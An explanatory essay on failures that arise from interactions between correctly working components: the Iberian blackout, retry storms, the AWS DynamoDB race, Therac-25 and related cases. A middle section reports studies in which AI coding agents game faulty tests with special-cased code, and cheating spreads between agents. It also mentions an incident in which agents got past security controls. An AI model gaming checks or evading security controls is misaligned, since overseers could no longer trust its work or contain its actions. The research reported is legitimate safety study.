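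In the half hour before the blackout, the grid's power flows and voltages went through two periods of oscillation. Operators stopped the oscillations by connecting more lines and cutting exports, both of which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to connect the rest by hand.

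| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output and absorb less reactive power | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid | |
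| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

Albustami and Taha (2025) describe the cascade in *The Iberian Blackout* as a positive feedback loop that overpowered the negative one. A relay, a device that disconnects equipment when it measures a dangerous value, cut off the plants near Granada while they were absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage on the grid side then rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts (kV). Each such rise brought other relays closer to their limits.

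For each pair of plants, Albustami and Taha divide the voltage rise that one plant's disconnection causes at the other's relay by that relay's remaining margin. If the ratio reaches one and the relay acts without delay, the second plant disconnects too. For example, a rise of 6 kV would trip a relay with 5 kV of margin but not one with 10 kV. The ratio serves the same purpose as a loop gain, although it is not quite one, and it increases as the margins shrink.

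Timing also mattered, because relays can act within a second, while transformers that adjust their voltage ratio typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each change. The panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically to voltage could have stopped the rise.

The grid's last line of defence also reinforced the feedback loop. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off pumps and customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but cutting demand also raises the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that these systems worked as designed but could not stop the collapse.

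### Which plants were working correctly?

The blackout is an interaction failure only to the extent that its components met their requirements. Spanish rules required plants to stay connected at voltages up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on the plant's age. Plants were allowed to disconnect above their limit to protect themselves, but any plant that disconnected below it was at fault, even if its relay worked as set.

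The Granada transformer appears to belong in the second group. The grid voltage was only 418 kV, but the relay measured the voltage on the transformer's other side. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, infers in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the transformer's ratio still suited the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so the voltage on that other side was too high. The company calls this disconnection inappropriate, along with others in Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres. The inappropriate disconnections with separate figures total about 1,090 of the 1,916 megawatts it counted in the three groups. For several other disconnections, it had no measurements from the point where the plant joined the grid.

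Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, but the European panel supports part of its case. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, and that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early ones. The final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026), explains that the plants' owners said they had no fault recordings. So nobody can say what share of the lost generation came from correctly working plants.

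The disconnections in the final seconds are the most likely to have been correct. Just after 12:33:23, the voltage at one substation passed 480 kV, the highest that Spain's rules required plants to withstand even briefly. By then the loop could continue even if every relay was set correctly.

Other parts of the loop mostly complied with their rules. Spanish law let wind and solar plants operate without responding to voltage, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the grid operator was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Conventional power stations may be an exception, because several provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time that morning, but the panel did not rule on whether this was a breach. The rules also left too little room for error, because they let the grid reach 435 kV while some plants could disconnect at that same voltage.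 This overlap did not start the cascade, which began at 418 kV, but it meant that even plants with correct settings could soon disconnect too.

An earlier incident shows that a badly timed disconnection did not have to cause a blackout. Shortly after 11:00, railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza disconnected much as the one near Granada did, with no major consequences. In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, Rouco (2026) estimates how much generation the south could lose before the voltage rose uncontrollably. At one substation near Seville, the estimated margin at 12:30 was 1,268 MW. According to a committee set up by the Spanish government, the first two groups of disconnections removed 1,085 MW, and the third brought the total to 1,635 MW. Rouco estimates that the margin would have been 2,758 MW with the mix of power stations that ran two days later,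 including five gas-fired units in Andalusia.

The energy companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned this analysis and supplied its data, and it assigns most of the responsibility to how the operator ran the grid. But the European panel's own simulations also indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The evidence therefore suggests that faulty settings probably started the disturbance and the state of the grid turned it into a blackout.

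### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer systems provide clearer examples, because the loop can run entirely through programs that work as intended. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), Nathan Bronson and colleagues gave the name *metastable failures* to cases where a temporary shock overloads a system and the overload continues after the shock ends. They report that this can happen without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

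Retries are such a feature. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, which is sensible if the network has lost a message. Suppose a server handles requests in order of arrival, with a capacity of 1,000 a second and a normal load of 800. Each client waits one second for an answer and retries at most twice, and the server can't tell which clients have given up.

If the server stops for half a second, 400 requests pile up. No request waits longer than a second, so none is retried, and the server clears the backlog in two seconds with its spare capacity of 200 requests a second.

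A two-second stop has a very different result. In the first second, 800 requests arrive, and in the next, another 800 arrive along with 800 retries, so 2,400 are waiting when the server starts again. That is 2.4 seconds of work, and every new client will give up before the server reaches its request. Each original request now produces three attempts, so 2,400 arrive every second and the queue grows by 1,400 a second. Ten seconds later, the wait is more than 16 seconds. The server is working at full capacity, but all its answers arrive too late to be useful.

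The original demand is still 800 requests a second, which the server handled easily before the stop. Operators would have to cut this demand below 333 a second for the queue to shrink, because the server can handle only 1,000 attempts a second and each request is tried three times. Staying below 333 all the time would prevent the failure but leave two-thirds of the server's capacity idle, so operators who want to use their machines efficiently have a reason to accept some risk of it.

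The loop gain changes with the state of the system. While the queue is short, no request fails and the gain is zero. Once the wait exceeds one second, every original request adds two more. Overvoltage relays similarly have no effect on the grid until the voltage reaches their threshold. A test that stays within normal conditions would show no feedback in either system.

The overload lasts because the server spends capacity on requests from clients that have stopped waiting, not only because clients retry. If it could discard expired requests without using any capacity, it would spend all its capacity on useful answers and catch up, because 1,000 is more than 800. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a simulated server that handles 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. The server soon recovers from a small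 surge in demand, but a larger one leaves it permanently busy, partly with repeats of requests it has already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute such failures to components that disturb each other as each tries to recover from a shock. They argue that the usual remedy, turning clients away, treats the symptom. In their model, handling original requests before retries can remove the failure, as can *backoff*, which makes clients wait longer before each retry. In the example above, the server would handle the 800 original requests first, which is within its capacity of 1,000. Handling original requests first works only if the server can distinguish them from retries.

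Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a symptom other than overload. At a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They present their account as the first to identify the causes of metastable failures, but control engineers have long studied how correcting mechanisms can destabilise each other. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) had already raised this objection to the paper by Bronson and colleagues, though he welcomed the attention it brought to the problem.

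These failures also occur outside simulations. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 of them in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), using public incident reports from 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures. Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, so the sample can't show how common these failures are overall. An Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 began with a race condition, but part of the system stayed overloaded for hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

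## Where do AI systems form feedback loops?

Feedback loops that contain AI models are often harder to find than retry storms, because part of the loop may run through customers, markets or road traffic. Every step of a retry storm happens inside computers, so engineers can in principle trace the whole loop.

### Loops through the outside world

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes such loops. In a *direct* feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. For example, an online shop's model may learn from customers' clicks, but customers can click only on the products it shows them. If it wrongly ranks a good product too low to be shown, nobody clicks on it, and the new data seem to confirm the ranking. Showing some products at random reduces the problem.

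In a *hidden* feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one model selects products and another selects reviews. If engineers improve the first model, users may click differently on the reviews too, which changes what the second model does. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model can affect what a rival firm's model buys.

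Sculley and colleagues state the rule that "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much all the others count, and even an improvement can do harm. Suppose one model's delivery estimates are ten minutes too short, and a second model has learned to add ten minutes. If engineers correct the first model, every final estimate will be ten minutes too long until someone retrains the second. The engineers may not know that the second model exists, because other teams can read a model's output from log files without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues write from experience and do not count how often any of this happens. They warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they act slowly, as they may when engineers rarely update the models.

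### Models that revise their own work

Language models can form a much faster loop. An agent reads the result of each step before it takes the next, so its output can affect its later input within seconds, without retraining.

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described an *in-context* form, in which a model that keeps refining its output against feedback also increases harmful side effects. For example, a model that repeatedly rewrites a post to attract more replies might make it more insulting each time.

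*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop of this kind with 184 programming problems. Each problem came with public tests, which pair an input with the expected output. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that both were wrong. A model wrote a program and then revised it up to eight times, each time after seeing one test that the program failed. Separate hidden tests measured whether the program was correct.

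Once the model writes a correct program, that program fails only the two wrong tests, so further feedback can only push the model away from the right answer. Because no correct program passes every public test, the loop can settle only on a wrong one.

All six models in the study got worse as they revised, and most had their largest drop at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 oscillated, often changing its program to satisfy a wrong test and then undoing the change when a correct test failed. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. For most of the six, the most common error was to decide they had misread the problem and solve a different one, which leaves no obvious trick in the program for a reviewer to notice.

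These failures start with a defective component, the wrong test, but the loop affects how much damage the test does. Chen and colleagues found that training can strengthen or weaken a model's response to wrong feedback. When they trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to improve its programs using feedback, the number of reward-hacking errors rose from 229 to 855. When the training included examples of wrong feedback, the number was 85. Over eight revisions, the success rate of the model trained without these examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%, while the success rate of the model trained with them rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The model trained with them did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, and the researchers suggest that it had become too cautious about all feedback. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they reduce a loop's gain, since a weaker response to false signals usually means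 a weaker response to true ones.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with design and analysis fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to try to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

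Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents running this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

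Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection when other agents could still see it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The choice of model mattered more than rejecting cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Does the cheating grow or die out?

Contagion is a group-level feedback loop because the more agents cheat, the more cheating other agents see. The loop's gain is the average number of new cheaters each cheater produces in the next round, and cheating keeps growing only if the gain is above one.

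Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to do either. On the first of two problems, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

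The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the free agents, and 11% cheated in the first round. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted some of the others. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Cheating therefore started separately in many places in the networks, and some of the later growth may also have come from agents who started cheating on their own.

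A smaller experiment allows a rough estimate of the gain. Agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and sometimes also saw warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty. If a cheater in a network has six neighbours who each respond as the agents in the experiment did, the gain is six times those agents' cheating rate.

| Warnings | Agents who cheated | Estimated gain |
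|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 80 | 4.6 |
| One | 12 of 80 | 0.9 |
| Two | 2 of 80 | 0.15 |

Cheating in the actual networks grew much more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 per round. Some neighbours were planted honest agents, and others were already cheating or had several cheating neighbours in common. Warnings helped there too, holding cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The data do not show where the growth on the first problem would have stopped.

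The habit of cheating also weakened when a new agent took over. When the same agent went directly on to a second problem with an empty record, it cheated in 70% of cases if it had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem, and in 32% if it had not. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a formula for the gain while cheats are still rare. Each agent sees k earlier solutions that passed an automatic check which cheats can fool. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat, and u the probability that it passes the check after seeing none. The gain is then

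R = k × θ / u.

Suppose k is 5, θ is 0.1 and u is 0.4. If 2% of the shared solutions are cheats, about 10% of agents see one, and a tenth of those copy it, so 1% of all attempts are cheats. About 40% of attempts pass the check and get shared, so cheats make up about 2.5% of the next round's solutions, a gain of 1.25. With easier problems, u might be 0.8, and the gain would fall to 0.625 because more honest solutions would be shared. Cheating should therefore spread most easily where agents struggle to solve the task honestly.

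The experiments fit this prediction. Hu and colleagues trained small models that cheated, then passed their code along chains of agents that had not received this training. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro increased along the chain even after the original source had left. Code comments justifying one of the cheats also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. The estimated gain was above one when the shared code contained such comments, so the gain can rise as a cheat spreads.

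Susceptibility varied widely between models. After seeing ten examples from one of the sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of cases and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Vaid found nearly the reverse for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but tested different versions and a different kind of cheat. A gain measured for one combination of model and task therefore does not reliably predict the gain for another.

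Contagion between agents sometimes dies out. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one of six agents on a coding project an idea to spread, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy. The idea often reached the others when this agent could write to all of them. When it could write to only one agent, which had to pass the idea on, the idea usually failed to spread beyond that agent. The researchers had optimized their messages for the first arrangement, so messages optimized for the second might spread further. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

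### Checks that arrive too late

Developers often add an agent that checks the others' claims, which creates negative feedback with a delay. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether this can cause overshoot, as it does in a simple delayed corrector. Groups of three agents estimated a number over about twenty rounds, and a program told each agent to correct its estimate by half of the measured error each time. With a delay of five steps, a simple corrector is stable only if it removes less than 28% of the measured error each time, so removing half should make the error swing ever more widely.

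With the delay, estimates swung well past the true value in both directions in at least 96% of runs for five of the six models, and in 58% for the sixth. With fresh measurements, this happened in at most 4% of runs for any model. But the program calculated the corrections, and the agents were instructed to follow them. The experiment shows that language models can pass on an instability that someone else designed. It provides little evidence about whether ordinary fact-checking is unstable.

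Itkin therefore ran a second study with 400 factual questions, in which another language model did the checking. The study did not establish whether a longer delay made errors vary more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer. Itkin was testing whether the loop stays stable, whereas work on language-model agents with memory, tools and planning, including robots, concentrates on how well they perform, according to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026).

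### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

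The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The arrangement works as long as cars need help at different times. Each request was reasonable on its own, but a large power cut caused many cars to request help at once.

The delays would count as a runaway loop only if they generated further requests, as retries do. One effect reduced requests, because a car stuck at one dark signal could not reach the next and ask about that one. Other effects could have created a loop. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. The blocked cars might have needed help too. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*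 reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency workers waited 53 minutes in at least one case. Stalled cars may have stayed in the road longer as a result.

None of these accounts shows that blocked cars sent more requests, so the evidence supports a shared overload rather than a loop. The timing also fits a shared overload. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first, but that requests overloaded the system as the cars met more dark signals towards evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, which may have been a separate cause. A backlog that continued after the power returned would have been strong evidence of a loop, but Waymo paused the service, so this could not be tested.

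Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to ask for help at dark traffic signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should help whether or not there was a feedback loop, because it removes the reason for the simultaneous requests.

### AI agents on call

Companies that run online services keep engineers *on call* to respond to alarms at any hour. In the blog post *On-Call is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. An agent would respond first, investigate, and fix what it can. It would call an engineer only when a problem is new, and would give them the evidence it had gathered. Tane has founded a company on this idea, though he expects most teams not to adopt it.

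Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that an AI agent on call is a form of control automation, because it observes a system and acts to keep it healthy. Hochstein accepts that such a controller has to be complex. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. But this complexity makes the combined system harder for people to understand when something goes wrong.

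Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but eventually an agent will meet a problem it can't handle, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. Engineers will join late and have to separate the original fault from the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent is still making more. Hochstein and Tane disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that it can't handle a problem before it acts.

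This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no case in which an on-call agent made an outage worse. The main evidence is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. The incident supports the claim that agents can act unexpectedly, but it does not show how often they would mishandle an outage.

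Two experiments are more direct evidence of how such a failure might happen. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 oscillated, reacting to the latest alarm and undoing its own earlier repair. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) describes a simulated population in which a controller adjusted a policy meant to reduce loneliness. A language model that chose the policy's settings freely did slightly worse than a policy that never changed. A formula that limited the size of each change did better than both, and its results varied less between runs. The comparison of how the settings moved covers only four runs, and the formula also differed from the language model in ways other than limiting changes.

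The San Francisco power cut suggests a different risk in Tane's plan. Even if every agent knows when to ask for help, a fault in a shared network could trigger alarms in hundreds of services, and their agents might all call the same few engineers at once. But engineers sometimes make outages worse too. Hochstein doesn't say how often either people or agents do this, and without both rates nobody can tell which is the safer first responder.

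## How do race conditions arise between correct programs?

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable, but bad timing can also cause accidents without one. In a race condition, the result depends on timing that nobody controls. This can happen whenever two programs use the same data at the same time, even if each works correctly alone.

### Two withdrawals from one account

Suppose a couple share an account that holds £100. One partner asks for £60 at cash machine A while the other asks for £70 at cash machine B. Both machines run the same program, which reads the balance, checks that it covers the withdrawal, writes back the reduced balance and then pays out. Run on its own, the program never pays out more than the account holds.

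Each machine checks its own copy of the balance, so only the order of the reads and writes matters. There are six possible orders.

| Order | Paid out | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads and refuses | £60 | £40 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads and refuses | £70 | £30 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | £130 | £30 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | £130 | £30 |
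| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | £130 | £40 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | £130 | £40 |

In the last four orders, both machines read £100 before either writes, so both checks pass and the bank pays out £30 more than the account held. The second write then overwrites the first, so the final balance is the same as after a correct run. The bank would notice the loss only if it compared the balance with the cash it had paid out.

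The machine that writes second has made a *stale read*, because another process has changed the value since the machine read it. Programmers call this kind of fault *check-then-act*. A concurrent run is *serializable* if it gives the same result as running the same tasks one after another in some order. Only the first two orders are serializable, since serving the partners one at a time never pays out £130.

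In contract terms, the program guarantees that it won't overpay, assuming nothing else changes the balance between its read and its write. Two copies of the program can break each other's assumption without either breaking its own contract.

Checking the balance again just before writing would make the fault rarer but not remove it, because the balance could still change between the second check and the write. The program has to make the check and the write indivisible. It can take a *lock*, which makes other programs wait until it has finished, or it can have the database write £40 only if the balance is still £100. If the balance has changed, the program starts again with the new one.

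### Why tests rarely find races

Two processes of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, which is 10! / (5! × 5!). Three such processes can interleave in 756,756 ways, and four in about 11.7 billion. Many of these orders are harmless and the dangerous ones may be very rare, but a tester usually can't choose which order the computer will follow.

Suppose a cash machine takes one millisecond between its read and its write, and the two partners each withdraw money at a random moment in the same hour. Their withdrawals will overlap about once in 1.8 million such hours. A thousand test runs would almost certainly miss the fault, but a bank that handled ten million such pairs a day would overpay five or six times daily.

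Some tools try unusual orders of events. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, which starts from a 28-day outage at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, notes that such tools only sample the possible events. The paper recommends also describing, in a form a computer can analyse, all the behaviours a system allows.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service run from Amazon Web Services' data centres in Northern Virginia. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into machines' numeric addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which share out incoming requests, so Amazon uses software to keep their addresses in DNS up to date.

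AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of this software. A *planner* regularly produces a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. An *enactor* then applies the plan to one DynamoDB name after another, using Amazon's DNS service, Route 53. Three enactors do the same work in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

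Before an enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one enactor had unusually long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed enactor | Second enactor | Plan in use for the main name |
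|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| 2 | Retries its updates to other names | Applies plan 120 to every name | 120 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 to the main name | Starts to clean up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 because it is old | None |

The first enactor's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 3. The deletion in step 4 removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region. It also left the records in a state that stopped every enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

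The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* questions why the clean-up deleted DNS records at all. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described the design in a talk that Kazuya posted as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and the public name points to the set in use, so deleting an old set is harmless unless the name points to it. Without the clean-up, the old plan would probably have stayed in use only until the next update.

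An enactor could update a name only while it held the lock for that name, but it checked the plan's age just once, before all the updates. A single lock held from the check to the last update would have prevented the overwrite. According to Howard, the team chose not to use locks that covered several names, because they would have made the system more complex. The team also considered it safe for two enactors to work at once because they would write the same records, but that is true only while both are applying the same plan.

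Whether the parts were correct depends on what the enactor was supposed to do. Howard says that Route 53 behaved normally throughout, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that the other programs departed from their code. But the enactor's check was meant to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one, which worked only if no newer plan took effect between the check and the update, and nothing in the system ensured that. AWS reasonably calls the race a "latent defect", although it did no harm until a slow enactor, a fast one and a clean-up coincided.

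Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the extra enactors, the locks and the clean-up were all meant to make the system more reliable. It also reports that Amazon built a formal model of the system after the outage and found that the original design had no such race and that later changes had introduced it. Even a perfect check of the original design would have missed the fault. To catch it, Amazon would have had to repeat the check after each change. Younas (2025) reproduced a simplified version of the race with Spin, a program that searches through possible orders of events, but acknowledges the benefit of hindsight.

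### How the outage spread

DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until 1:50 the next afternoon. Amazon's server manager holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to keep it, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the manager's computers, and by 5:28 the manager had restored all the leases.

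New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The load balancers' health-check system put these servers into service anyway. Some checks on healthy equipment failed because the settings had not arrived, then passed shortly afterwards, so the system kept removing the equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. Engineers switched off this response at 9:36 a.m. Some customers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m.

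This was another race condition, because the result of a check depended on whether it ran before or after the settings arrived. Normally the settings arrived quickly enough that the order didn't matter.

Amazon switched off the planner and enactors worldwide, and promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before using them again. Its other planned repairs dealt with the consequences:

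- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks
- tests of how the server manager recovers from an outage
- a control that slows incoming work when the queue for network settings grows

These repairs would also help after a DynamoDB outage with a different cause.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six patients known to have received massive overdoses from it between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment.

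In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. Several tasks in the software were running at the same time:

1. The keyboard task stored the chosen treatment in shared memory and recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, which meant that the entry was complete.
2. The data-entry task read the treatment, chose the beam settings and spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. It should have watched for changes throughout, but a coding error made it stop after the first of several short waits.
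3. Another task read the treatment from the same shared memory and moved the turntable.

If the operator corrected the treatment and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The software apparently did not compare the two. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads, but later simulations indicated 16,500 to 25,000. The screen showed an underdose. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

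AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident but could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the fault depended on typing speed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. The operator had become faster with experience, which increased the risk. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first accident.

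A different race caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. Nobody established which software errors, if any, caused the other three overdoses.

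### Why the missing interlocks mattered

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same data-entry fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription. The fault was only a nuisance because the Therac-20 had *interlocks*, independent protective devices that kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

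On the Therac-20, this fault could cause an overdose only if the protective circuits also failed. Suppose the race occurs in one treatment in 10,000, and the circuits independently fail to respond one time in 10,000. An overdose would then occur once in 100 million treatments. Without the circuits, the same software would cause an overdose once in 10,000 treatments. The old code was tolerable only if other equipment would block a dangerous beam, and AECL removed much of that equipment.

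The interlocks on the Therac-20 also hid the evidence, because a potentially fatal error showed up as a blown fuse. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out remaining programming errors, partly because AECL assumed that use in the field had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining why.

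AECL eventually corrected the known errors and added independent hardware, including a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that nobody could be certain they had found every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new protection would prevent catastrophic results. Such protection is a stronger basis for safety than a claim to have removed every race condition.

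Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, cites the two machines as evidence that software's safety depends on its context, because the same flaws killed people on only one of them. This is right about the harm, but the software was incorrect on both machines, since it could prepare a different treatment from the one on the screen. The tasks also shared memory without proper synchronization, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, and the software checked a shared value and changed it in separate steps. The Therac-25's software was therefore a defective component that became lethal when engineers removed the protection around it.

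### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Nearly two hours earlier, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working without warning. According to GE Energy, which made the software, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop (*Tracking the Blackout bug*, The Register, 2004).

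The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and it had gone undetected through more than three million hours of operation. GE's team took about eight weeks to find it and had to add delays to the program to reproduce it. A backup server did not help, because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

The operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of new alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. In effect, they were making a stale read themselves. They discounted phone calls about problems while three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. With a timestamp showing when the alarm program last completed a check, they could have noticed that it had stopped.

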